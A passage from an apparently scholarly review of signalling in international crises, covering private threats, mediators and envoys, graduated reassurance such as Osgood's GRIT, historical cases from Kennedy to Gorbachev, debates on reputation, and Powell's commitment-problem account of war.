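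This does more to explain why a private threat can work than why anyone believes it. The 55 percent in the example must be based on something, such as troop movements or the sender's record of honesty. Still, some evidence suggests that a threat loses little credibility by being private. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which 1,203 American citizens judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both kinds of threat raised their estimates, public threats only slightly more. The participants were ordinary citizens reading about invented crises, but Min and Katagiri studied government documents from the Berlin crisis and found that private statements often carried more weight with officials than public ones.

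### Asking for less than everything

Trager argues that private talks can be believed when the two sides have a second issue in dispute, even if there is no audience and no future reputation at stake. In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev, "We are not now talking about Laos". By treating Laos as open to compromise, he gave Khrushchev more reason to believe that the United States would not give way on Berlin.

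In Trager's numerical example, a sender makes demands on two issues and a target decides what to concede. A peaceful outcome gives the sender 50, minus 35 for each important issue it loses and 5 for each unimportant one. War gives it 20, so it will fight over an important issue but not over an unimportant one. Each issue has a 60 percent chance of being important to the sender, and only the sender knows which are.

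If the sender says that only the first issue matters, the target concedes that one and keeps the other. If the sender says that both matter, a partial concession is pointless, so the target concedes either both or neither. It concedes both 64 percent of the time, resisting only when both issues matter greatly to it as well. The sender's average payoffs, worked out from Trager's numbers, are:

| What the sender would really fight over | If it claims both issues | If it claims only the first |
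|---|---|---|
| Both issues | 39.2 | 20 |
| Only the first | 39.2 | 45 |
| Neither | 46.4 | 45 |

A sender that cares only about the first issue does better by admitting it. Claiming both issues would give it a chance of winning everything, but also a 36 percent chance of having to fight for what it could have had peacefully. Its statement is therefore completely believable.

The claim to care about both issues is less reliable, because a sender that would fight over neither also makes it. The target still learns something, because a sender that cares about only one issue does not make this claim. Before the claim, the target puts the chance that the sender would fight over both at 36 percent. Afterwards, the chance is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent. A large demand is informative because the sender gives up a smaller concession that it could have had for certain.

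Trager proves that some bluffing always remains in his model. He also finds that talk works best against a stubborn target. In another of his examples, as the chance that the target would give up the first issue rather than fight rises from 10 to 70 percent, the risk of war falls from 73 to 43 percent. But when the target becomes even more likely to yield, the sender can no longer signal as precisely, and the risk jumps from under 40 percent to over 60. If the two sides could not talk at all, it would be even higher, at 71 percent.

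This view depends on how the target interprets a modest demand. If it takes any offer to compromise as a sign of weakness, no sender will make one, so the target will never learn that it was wrong.

It is also unclear how far these results apply when states can divide what they are disputing. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, note that virtually all signalling models, including Sartori's and Kurizaki's, treat the prize as all or nothing, whereas models that explain war by private information let the two sides split it. When they allowed a split in a model of public commitments, a resolved state could prove its resolve only by committing to demand so much that no acceptable deal remained. They left open whether private messages have the same problem. Trager's model lets the sides trade one issue for another, but each issue still goes entirely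 to one side.

### Why a friend's warning counts for more

A government that can't convince its adversary directly may ask a third party to do it. Kydd (2002), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator's neutrality makes its warnings hard to believe, though many practitioners think mediators should be neutral.

In the earlier bargaining example, A can demand 62, which B always accepts, or 80, which B accepts only if war would hurt it badly. Suppose a mediator has studied B and advises A. If she wants only peace, she'll say B is ready to fight, whatever she has learned, because A will then demand 62. A can see this, so it ignores her.

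Suppose that she also wants A to do well. Each unit of territory that A gets adds m to her utility, and a war subtracts 20. Based on her research, she estimates the chance that B would yield to the larger demand at either 70 or 20 percent.

If a demand for 80 has a 70 percent chance of being accepted, an honest report leads A to make it. A then gets an average of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74, before subtracting its own losses from war. That is 12 more than if the envoy had lied. The 30 percent risk of war lowers her payoff by 6, so she tells the truth if 12m is more than 6, or m is above 0.5, where m is the weight she gives A's share. If the chance is only 20 percent, lying would raise A's average share from 62 to 64 but bring an 80 percent risk of war, which would lower her payoff by 16. She would lie only if m were above 8. If m is between 0.5 and 8, A can believe either report. The envoy must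 favour A somewhat, but not so strongly that she would push it into reckless demands.

If A starts out thinking there is an even chance that B will yield, the mediator's advice lowers the risk of war from 50 to 18 percent. But a believable mediator can also make war more likely. If A had put the chance of B yielding at only 35 percent, it would have demanded 62 without her advice and avoided war. Her encouragement would sometimes persuade A to demand more, raising the risk of war from zero to 9 percent. Kydd found both effects in his own model, but he thought the harmful one would arise less often in practice, since a side already prepared to make large concessions is less likely to end up in a dispute that needs mediation.

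His main examples are from the Falklands and Kosovo. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight to recover the islands they had seized. He was right, but he sympathised with Britain, so he had reason to say this even if he doubted it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to accept terms only slightly better than those he had rejected before NATO began bombing. Russian officials had told Milošević to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and Russia was close to Serbia and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. NATO gained from using a mediator who favoured its opponent, because Milošević would listen to him. The two cases are not fully comparable, however, because NATO had already been bombing Serbia for weeks, while Britain had mainly sent a fleet.

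A mediator also needs her own sources of information. If she only repeats what B tells her, B will lie to her just as it would have lied to A.

### What an envoy adds to an embassy

During the Falklands mediation, Haig sent Vernon Walters to see General Galtieri alone and tell him in Spanish that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." Sending Walters was a more reliable way than a public statement to make sure that Galtieri heard the warning in plain words and to find out that it had failed.

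An ambassador usually works from written instructions and reports to a foreign ministry, where many officials may read his cables. A special envoy can report directly to the leader who sent him. If the other side knows he is close to that leader, as Robert Kennedy was when he met the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin during the Cuban missile crisis, it can be fairly sure the message comes from the leader. An envoy with authority to bargain can also say which demands his government would drop. In Trager's model, this information makes the remaining demands believable. If the visit stays secret, the other side can yield without humiliation, as in Kurizaki's model. The leader can also deny that the envoy spoke for him, which makes it safer to explore a concession.

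Some of these advantages undermine each other. In Sartori's account, a liar suffers because others learn that he lied, but a leader who can disown his envoy may escape the blame. An envoy who is a close friend of the president can also prove that the president sent a message, but not that he means it.

David Lindsey's research on delegated diplomacy, including his 2017 article *Diplomacy through Agents*, applies a similar logic to a state's own diplomats. A diplomat who has some sympathy for the country he deals with is less willing to frighten it with a false threat, so that country has more reason to believe him. But he may also press his own government's case less hard. A leader's closest ally, who wants whatever the leader wants, lacks this independent credibility.

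A leader who bypasses the embassy may also lose the benefit of the ambassador's relationships in the host country. In a 2021 article, *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, Matt Malis used the regular rotation of American ambassadors to estimate their influence. He found that a change of ambassador raised the risk of conflict with the host country and reduced American exports to it. This suggests that relationships built over years matter, and an envoy on a two-day visit has little time to build them.

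Marcus Holmes is more optimistic about meeting in person. Drawing on neuroscience, he argued in 2013 that people read each other's intentions from expressions and gestures that they can't fully control, so leaders learn things face to face that they wouldn't learn from letters. But people can misread these cues. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Min and Katagiri also warn that talks starting between leaders are less likely to stay private, which encourages both sides to posture.

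Envoys pose a further difficulty because the adversary sees the envoy's demeanor, not the leader's. An honest envoy whose government has misled him will look sincere, so the adversary has to judge what he knows as well as whether he is honest. Japan sent Saburō Kurusu to Washington in November 1941 to help its ambassador negotiate, and Kurusu later maintained that he had not known about the plan to attack Pearl Harbor.

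The other government may also doubt whether an envoy understands the dispute. William Burns, whom President Biden sent to Moscow in 2021, had been ambassador there. President Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner came from the property business and were chosen largely for their closeness to him. An envoy without expertise may miss which concession matters, or may report a vague answer as agreement.

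### When sending an envoy is itself costly

Sending an envoy usually takes little more than a flight and the envoy's time, so a leader who plans to attack can do it as easily as one who wants a settlement. A leader planning an attack may even gain from it, because talks can lull the target or persuade other countries that he tried to avoid war. The mission is a costly signal only if something about it would deter an insincere leader from sending the envoy.

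Giving the envoy authority to make a deal on the spot might make private talks believable. Suppose a leader has decided on war. Lulling the target is worth 2 to him, but he would lose 10 if the target accepted his terms and he had to call off the attack. He would not send an envoy with that authority if the chance of acceptance were above one in five. This only works if he can't easily disown the agreement, so publishing the envoy's powers or the terms would make the signal stronger but the talks less secret.

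A leader can also hold back his forces while a trusted adviser is in the adversary's capital. This is reassuring because delay most hurts a government that was counting on surprise, but the reassurance ends when the adviser goes home. Sending an envoy the adversary already trusts may also help, if the envoy would resign and protest on discovering that his government had used him as a decoy.

Criticism at home is a less reliable penalty. Hawks may denounce a leader for talking to the enemy, but a leader who soon goes to war will silence them. The criticism may therefore do the least harm to the leader whom the adversary has most reason to fear.

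These costs mainly help make an envoy's offers and assurances believable. They do little for private threats, because a leader who lacks the resolve to carry out a threat can still back down quietly afterwards.

### Secrecy, leaks and repeated conflict

Secret talks can give negotiators room to discuss concessions that their publics would reject at first. But as Mikhail Troitskiy argued in a talk reported by Tufts University, people at home may refuse to ratify a deal that surprises them. In half-secret talks, mediators can't reveal which side is obstructing an agreement and may get the blame when it stalls. Either side can also leak true or false accounts of the talks. Troitskiy applied this to the American effort to end the war in Ukraine, which had alternated between private channels and bursts of public optimism.

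Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, examine leaks between two groups that meet in every generation. A normal group prefers peace if it expects the other side to be peaceful, while a bad group always attacks. Each generation remembers only one earlier meeting and may misremember it. Before the groups act, one can privately send the other a reassuring message.

A free message is useless in this model, because a bad group wants the other side to lower its guard just as much as a normal group does. The model has no reputation for honesty to lose, no second issue to give up and no sympathetic mediator. A costly message can help. Suppose that, for a normal group, mutual peace is worth 1, attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 0.5, mutual conflict is worth 0 and being attacked while peaceful is worth −1. The group will choose peace only if it is at least two-thirds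 sure that the other side will too. In the equilibrium that Gyarmathy and Lukyanov describe, bad groups copy the costly message just often enough to leave the receiver at this threshold, so the receiver sometimes risks peace.

They conclude that costly private messages make new conflicts rarer but don't shorten those that begin. Fighting ends only when someone mistakes an attack for a peaceful act. If this happens in one meeting out of ten, a conflict lasts ten meetings on average, with or without messages.

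Even a small chance of a leak changes the long-run result. Later generations may trust each other permanently if the public learns that a reassurance led to peace, or may never attempt reassurance again if it learns that one failed. Both outcomes are possible under the same conditions, depending on what people expect. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore favour private channels unless the public is likely to treat one success as a reason for lasting trust.

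Their proof has a questionable step, however. They claim that only a group with an alarming memory sends the costly message, because a group with a good memory would gain less from it. By their own definitions, the group with a good memory should gain more, because it thinks the other side is more likely to be normal and open to persuasion. Their conclusion that costly messages prevent new conflicts depends on this step, but their proof that free talk fails does not.

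## The view that graduated restraint can win trust

Governments send most of the signals discussed so far to show that they will fight. A government that does not want to attack has to convince its adversary of that instead. Two states that want peace can still go to war, because each arms out of fear and neither can be sure that the other's weapons are for defence. Theorists call this the security dilemma. Supporters of graduated restraint think one state can escape it by giving something up first, watching the response, and then giving up more.

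### Osgood's rules for going first

The psychologist Charles Osgood set out the best-known version of this view in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told a student group that the arms race gave grounds for hope, because it had shown how readily the great powers responded to each other's moves.

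Osgood worded his rules differently over the years, but in substance they tell a government to:

1. keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, whatever else it gives up;
2. keep enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack;
3. begin with steps that carry little risk, and take larger ones only as the other side responds;
4. vary the steps in kind and place, so that they don't pile up into one weakness;
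5. announce each step beforehand, as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension;
6. invite the other side to respond, without dictating how;
7. carry out each step on schedule, even if the other side has promised nothing;
8. continue for some time even if no response comes;
9. choose steps that are unambiguous and that the other side can check for itself.

In ordinary bargaining, each side waits for the other to promise something. Under GRIT, one side makes a concession without waiting, at the risk that the other takes it and gives nothing back. A Belfer Center article describes the steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Doing both is hard because an adversary may discount a step that could soon be reversed.

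### How large a concession has to be

Andrew Kydd, whose argument about biased mediators was discussed earlier, modelled this problem in a 2000 article and a 2005 book. In his model, a trustworthy state prefers to return the other side's cooperation, while an exploiter prefers to take advantage of it. A concession is informative only if it is large enough that an exploiter would not make it just to appear trustworthy, but small enough that a trustworthy state would risk it.

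An invented example shows how large a concession must be to distinguish a trustworthy state from an exploiter. Suppose that winning the other side's trust is worth 8 to a trustworthy state and 5 to an exploiter. Both would make a concession that meant a loss of 3, so it would reveal nothing, and neither would make one that meant a loss of 10. But a loss of 6 would leave the trustworthy state 2 better off and the exploiter 1 worse off, so only the trustworthy state would make that concession. The same is true of any loss between 5 and 8.

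If the exploiter could use that trust to seize something valuable, raising its later gain from 5 to 9, it would copy every concession that a trustworthy state was willing to make. No concession could then show that a state was trustworthy. A concession costing 8.5 would even reveal the exploiter, because a trustworthy state would not make one that large.

Kydd's result therefore depends on trustworthy states being willing to risk more for cooperation than exploiters are. His model derives this from what each type wants. In the version that Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe, two states choose at the same moment whether to cooperate, see what happened, and then choose again. The payoffs in the second round are:

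| What happens | Payoff to a trustworthy state | Payoff to an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It takes advantage of the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other takes advantage of its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

First-round payoffs are the same numbers multiplied by α, which measures how much is at stake in the first round compared with the second. Suppose α is 1 and each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is trustworthy. If only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, a trustworthy state expects 1/3 × (2 + 2) − 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from cooperating and 1/3 from holding back. An exploiter expects 2/3 from holding back, because it takes advantage of any trustworthy partner at once, and 1/3 × (1 + 2) − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3 from pretending to be trustworthy. So only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, and each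 state learns from the other's choice whether it is trustworthy.

If α were 0.2, the exploiter would benefit from pretending to be trustworthy, because it would lose little in the first round and gain a lot in the second. If α were 3, even a trustworthy state would hold back. With these payoffs and odds, the two types act differently when α is between 2/3 and 2.

Kydd showed that such a range exists however little the two sides trust each other, and concluded that two trustworthy states can always find a way to reassure each other. But the range can be very narrow. If each side sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is trustworthy, α has to be between 0.2 and 0.25. Osgood's advice to start small is sound when distrust is this deep, but a government could easily start too small and take a step that an exploiter would also take.

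### What players do in the laboratory

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold and his colleagues tested GRIT in a series of experiments in the 1970s and 1980s. Their participants, mostly students, played repeated rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by taking advantage of the other but both do badly if both try it. The opponent followed a script, typically competing at first to create distrust and then switching strategy. Under GRIT, it announced that it wanted to cooperate, said what it would do next and did it, even when the participant had just taken advantage of it. In the comparison groups, it either copied the participant's previous move or cooperated about half the time.

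Participants generally cooperated more when their opponent followed the GRIT script, including those the researchers had identified beforehand as competitive. This is good evidence that announced and consistent concessions can lead people to cooperate. However, the opponent using GRIT in these games really was going to cooperate, so the experiments did not test whether participants could tell a sincere opponent from one using the same announcements to set a trap.

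Yoder and Haynes tested this using Kydd's model. They recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and randomly gave each one the payoffs of a trustworthy or an exploitative player from the table above, converted into cents and dollars. Players knew the probability that their partner was trustworthy (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) but not the partner's type. First-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

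Kydd's mechanism worked in the direction he predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative moves when the first round mattered least, so cooperation revealed little about whether a player was trustworthy. Their share rose to nearly 85 percent when the first round mattered most, but many trustworthy players were then too cautious to cooperate at all. Pairs of trustworthy players did best when the first round's importance was between these extremes.

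Even so, trustworthy pairs cooperated much less often than the model predicts. In the most favourable condition, only 54 percent of them cooperated in the second round, when the model predicts that all would. When the odds of a trustworthy partner were one-third, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Many players were more suspicious than the odds justified, and it cost them money. In one high-trust condition, players who cooperated at first earned an average of $0.91, while those who held back earned $0.65.

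Political leaders may calculate better than students, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, but nobody tells leaders the true odds that an adversary is trustworthy or exactly how much it values each outcome.

### Why good intentions are harder to prove than resolve

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, gives three reasons why it is harder for a state to prove that it is peaceful than to prove that it will fight.

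One is that power shifts. A rising state with hostile plans does well to cooperate and avoid provoking opposition while it is weak, then make its demands later. This could raise the exploiter's gain from 5 to 9 in the invented example above. China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but some observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same. Growing power makes threats more credible, however, because a rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing later.

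Another problem is that even honest states have to give something up to reassure others. A resolved government can make a public threat without ever incurring an audience cost, but a peaceful government that cuts its army is weaker against everyone, including third parties. It can't easily rely on audience costs instead, because a hawkish public may not punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. Yoder cites experiments that found audience costs to be weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent.

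Other states must still work out which aims lie behind a state's behaviour. Nazi Germany presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans, which made its aims look limited. Limited aims can also look broader than they are. The United States clashed with Britain over several disputes in the Western Hemisphere in the late nineteenth century, but once these were settled in America's favour, the two countries' remaining goals proved largely compatible. A state making threats has less reason to mislead. In Trager's model, it often does better by admitting which issue it would fight over.

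Yoder bases his case on a comparison of the mechanisms that theorists have proposed, not on how often each kind of signal succeeds. He also assumes that leaders can readily create large audience costs when they make threats. If they can't, the gap between threats and reassurance is smaller than he suggests.

Yoder still thinks reassurance is possible. He suggests, for example, that a declining state could partly contain a rising one regardless of how the rising state behaves. A hostile state would then gain less by pretending to be friendly. In the invented example, a concession involving a loss of 6 would become informative again if this policy cut the exploiter's gain from 9 to 5 while the trustworthy state's gain stayed above 6.

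### Kennedy's test halt, 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere unless another country did. The Diplomat (2014) reports that the Soviet Union responded quickly. *Pravda* and *Izvestia*, which together had 10 million readers, printed the speech in full, and Moscow stopped jamming the Voice of America's recording of it. The next day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to an initiative that Washington favoured. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

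The sequence closely resembles GRIT, and advocates often cite it. But Kennedy gave up little. The United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, could go on testing underground, and could resume atmospheric tests if Kennedy changed his mind, so a state that meant to exploit the other side's restraint could have made the same gesture.

The Belfer Center article goes too far in saying that the exchange led directly to the treaty. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold test-ban talks in Moscow. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, the public was worried about fallout, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. The halt probably made agreement easier between governments that were already moving towards it.

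### Sadat's visit to Jerusalem, 1977

The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, gave up much more when he flew to Jerusalem on 19 November 1977 and addressed the Israeli parliament the next day. Egypt had launched a surprise attack on Israel only four years earlier, and no Arab leader had made such a public visit. By going, Sadat in effect recognised Israel before it had agreed to return any territory. His foreign minister resigned, and several Arab governments turned against him.

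Shortly before Sadat's visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, Israel's chief of staff, Mordechai Gur, warned publicly that Sadat might be preparing another deception. The visit persuaded many Israelis that he was not. An Egyptian leader planning a new war would have needed the Arab support that Sadat was giving up, and he could not have regained it by calling the trip a mistake. The visit fits Kydd's model better than GRIT, which begins with small steps, because Sadat took one large, irreversible step.

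Still, the visit did not produce peace by itself. Israeli and Egyptian envoys had met secretly in Morocco that September, so each side already had some idea of what the other might accept. Sadat needed American support for a struggling economy, and Israel had a strong interest in keeping its most powerful Arab opponent out of any future war. Talks stalled within months, and the two sides needed President Carter's mediation to reach the Camp David accords in September 1978 and a treaty the following March.

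### Gorbachev's cuts, 1988

Mikhail Gorbachev's first major attempt at unilateral restraint failed to win a matching step. He suspended Soviet nuclear tests from 6 August 1985 and offered to extend the suspension if the United States also stopped testing. The Reagan administration kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. American officials argued that the Soviets had just finished a series of tests while the United States still had new warheads to develop.

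*Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) concludes from this case and two others that a state is more likely to get a response if both sides are at similar stages of military modernisation and if its step is costly and hard to reverse. It also advises raising the idea privately first, so that the other side is less likely to dismiss it as propaganda. This qualifies Osgood's emphasis on public announcements, though private notice is clearly not enough, since Gorbachev had written to Reagan about a moratorium seven weeks before declaring one.

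On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 within two years and withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. NATO had long feared that these forces would lead a surprise attack, so a Soviet government planning one would have been reluctant to lose them. Kydd counts the withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe among the costly signals that changed American minds.

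Gorbachev's earlier concessions did not change American views of him at once. George H. W. Bush's new administration spent early 1989 reviewing its policy, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested publicly that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. The strongest doubts faded after Moscow let communist governments in eastern Europe fall later that year, a far larger concession.

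The Soviet Union was also short of money, and might have cut its army whatever it thought of the West. American officials could have relaxed because their rival was getting weaker, without concluding that it had become friendlier. The Soviet decline and the signals came at the same time, so the case doesn't show how much of the new trust came from the signals. It is even weaker evidence about rising states, whose future behaviour worries their rivals more.

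### Restraint attached to a threat

A government close to war often makes threats while trying to reassure, so it faces the assurance dilemma described earlier. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly, 2024) applied that dilemma to bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme.

For example, suppose a target would lose 4 by complying and 10 if the threatening state punished it (these numbers are also invented). It expects punishment 90 percent of the time if it refuses and 20 percent of the time if it complies. On average it would lose 9 by refusing and 4 + 2 = 6 by complying, so it complies. If a military build-up raises those chances to 95 and 70 percent, it would lose 9.5 by refusing and 11 by complying, so it refuses, even though it finds the threat more convincing than before.

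Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, explains why a target might expect punishment after complying, and what the threatening state can do about it:

| What the target fears | What the threatening state can do |
|---|---|
| It faces several demands, and meeting one will not end the punishment for the others | Tie each punishment to a separate demand |
| Another government, or a rival faction, will punish it anyway | Show that it controls those who might spoil the deal |
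| Its concession will reveal secrets that invite new threats | Show that it already knows those secrets |

He cites studies that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on the counting method. Poor assurances may partly explain these low rates, though governments also tend to threaten the opponents who are least likely to give in.

More direct evidence comes from Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded recognition of its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus. Some respondents read that China was militarily superior in the region, and others read that the United States was. They also read either that China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or that it had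 later pressed for more.

Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more believable on a five-point scale, but made China's assurance about 0.2 points less believable. A record of restraint made the assurance about 0.3 points more believable and had no clear effect on the threat. Such a record also made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand. Chinese superiority reduced resistance too, because in this scenario it strengthened the threat more than it weakened the assurance.

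The respondents were ordinary citizens, and the researchers told them plainly whether China had kept its word. A government's real record is harder to interpret. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to dismantle Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government during an uprising. Cebul and colleagues say this "arguably" breached those assurances.

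## Three reasons to doubt that signals decide between war and peace

Threats, private talks and graduated restraint are ways of changing what an adversary believes. Sceptics question whether these signals matter as much as they do in the models. Some think adversaries interpret a signal to fit what they already believe about the sender. Others think governments judge a threat by the armies and stakes involved, and take little notice of gestures or past conduct. Still others argue that two sides can go to war even if they understand each other perfectly, because one of them cannot make a binding promise about its future conduct.

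### Concessions put down to pressure, threats put down to character

Robert Jervis drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman when he distinguished signals from indices, as *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* notes. Goffman had studied how people perform to shape the impression they make on others. The audience decides what such a performance means, even though the performer controls it.

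Jervis argued in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* that recipients of signals tend to see what they expect, particularly when the evidence is ambiguous and they hold their beliefs confidently. Leaders also give their own pressure too much credit when an adversary does what they want, but when it does something harmful, they assume it meant to all along and rarely ask whether they frightened it. A government that pulls back troops to calm a crisis may therefore convince its adversary that pressure works.

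Ole Holsti's 1962 study of statements by John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, found that when Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he tended to attribute the change to Soviet weakness or failure, and thought no better of the Soviet government. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have the men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

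Two observers can draw different conclusions from the same costly signal, as an invented example shows. The first thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is peaceful, and then the rival gives up a border fortress. If this observer believes that a peaceful rival would do this 80 percent of the time and a hostile one 20 percent, it should raise its estimate to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31 percent. The second observer also starts at 10 percent but thinks the rival is so short of money that even a hostile government would give up the fortress 80 percent of the time, as often as a peaceful one. Its estimate should therefore stay at 10 percent.

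Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and international politics*, applied a similar idea to reputations for resolve. Observers put behavior they dislike down to character and expect it again, but they put behavior they like down to circumstances and draw no lesson from it. They therefore expect an adversary that stands firm to do so again, but don't assume that one that backs down will back down next time. An ally that backs down looks unreliable, while one that stands firm earns little credit. Mercer concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for, because a state that backs down will not look weak to its adversaries and one that fights will not look much more dependable to its allies.

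He tested this on crises between the European powers before 1914, where it is hard to tell a biased reading from a sensible one. In March 1909 Russia gave in to a German demand that it accept Austria's annexation of Bosnia. The Russian army had not yet recovered from the war with Japan, so a German official who attributed the concession to circumstances would have been right, and in 1914 Russia did fight.

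The best reply to Jervis and Mercer is that signalling models allow for observers who read new evidence in the light of old beliefs, which Jervis himself stressed is often reasonable. Both observers of the fortress updated correctly, given what each believed about the rival's finances. A sender who expects a concession to be put down to money troubles can look for one that money troubles would not explain, or make several. American officials explained away Gorbachev's early concessions, but most had stopped doing so by the end of 1989.

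The reply does not address the bias Mercer describes. If observers attribute firmness to character and retreat to circumstances regardless of the facts, no choice of signal can fully correct for it. Yarhi-Milo argues that a government's political leaders and intelligence agencies find different kinds of evidence credible, so a signal may persuade one group but not the other.

### Counting divisions

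Daryl Press thinks that leaders in a crisis assess threats coolly. He said that a country with the power to carry out a threat and an interest in doing so will be believed "even if the country has bluffed in the past" (quoted by Dartmouth, where he taught). *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) examined how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. It found that they believed the threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany. Britain and France's record of keeping or breaking promises did not drive the Germans' judgement.

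In his later book *Calculating Credibility*, quoted in The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”*, he also noted that leaders who ignore an adversary's record still take great care of their own, because they assume that the adversary is watching it. Acting on that assumption can be a serious mistake. According to Palgrave's *The Credibility Trap*, the United States intervened in Vietnam mainly to protect its credibility, yet Soviet archives and interviews with former officials later suggested that Moscow had never doubted American resolve.

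If Press is right, a signal should work only when it changes the balance of power or the sender's interest in fighting. Mobilisation could still work because it improves the odds of winning, and public promises could work because they give a leader a new interest in standing firm. His argument casts the most doubt on spending money purely for show and on fighting over something minor in order to be believed later.

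The German evidence is more mixed than Press's conclusion suggests. On 22 August 1939 Hitler told his commanders that Britain and France had taken on obligations "which neither is in a position to fulfill", an argument based on power. But Powell (2006) reviewed the same crisis in *War as a Commitment Problem* and concluded that Hitler also expected the two countries to back down over Poland because they had accepted his occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia that March.

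Scholars dispute what that acceptance revealed. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders believed the military balance had already moved in Germany's favour by 1936, and made concessions to gain time to rearm. If so, a German who read those concessions as proof of weak resolve was mistaken, and would have judged Britain better by comparing the two countries' forces.

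The broader objection to Press is that governments can't observe each other's interests directly. An adversary can count warships, but it has to guess how much a government cares about a distant island, and past conduct is one of the few kinds of evidence it has. *Revisiting Reputation*, the statistical study mentioned earlier, gives the Falklands as an example. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would bargain over the islands rather than use force. Argentine leaders reasoned this way before the invasion, but once the crisis had begun they said only that Britain didn't care enough to fight. A historian who read only the papers from the crisis would therefore have missed the influence of Britain's past conduct.

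The study's figures support this. A state that had yielded in a dispute the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. A recent retreat over territory raised the likelihood of a new territorial challenge more than fifteenfold, while a retreat over something else had no clear effect on it. Some of the overall increase may reflect quarrels that the first concession left unsettled. When the study left out challenges from the state that had won the concession, the increase fell from more than 100 percent to about 60 percent.

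I think both sides can be right about different cases. When a country's capital is attacked, there is little doubt about its interest in fighting, so observers learn little more from its record. The record matters more when the country's interest is unclear. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review Jervis co-wrote, describes scholars as moving towards agreement that reputation matters under particular conditions, but criticises how little they still knew about the psychology of the people drawing the inferences.

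### War with nothing hidden

Powell's objection applies even if an adversary reads every signal correctly. In the bargaining models described earlier, full information prevents war because a threatened state always does better by conceding whatever its opponent would accept instead of fighting. Powell thought this gave a strange account of 1939. Britain became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as it grew surer of what that was; it did not go to war through misjudging how much he wanted and offering slightly too little. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east, he could see no way of accommodating him.

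The later years of long civil wars are also hard to blame on hidden information. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. After that much fighting, each side usually knows the other's strength and resolve fairly well.

A two-period example shows how war can happen without any private information. A and B must divide 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. If B attacks today, it wins with probability 0.6. The winner takes both amounts, and each side loses 10 in the fighting. B therefore expects 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 from war, and A expects 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70. By tomorrow A will be much stronger, and B's probability of winning a war over the second 100 would be only 0.1. Both sides know all these numbers.

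Both sides would prefer any peaceful division that gives B between 110 and 130 over the two days to war. They might agree, for instance, to give B 60 each day. But tomorrow B could expect only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from fighting, so if A names the terms then, it will leave B nothing, and B will have to accept. B can therefore rely only on what it receives today, which is at most 100. It attacks because it expects 110 from war.

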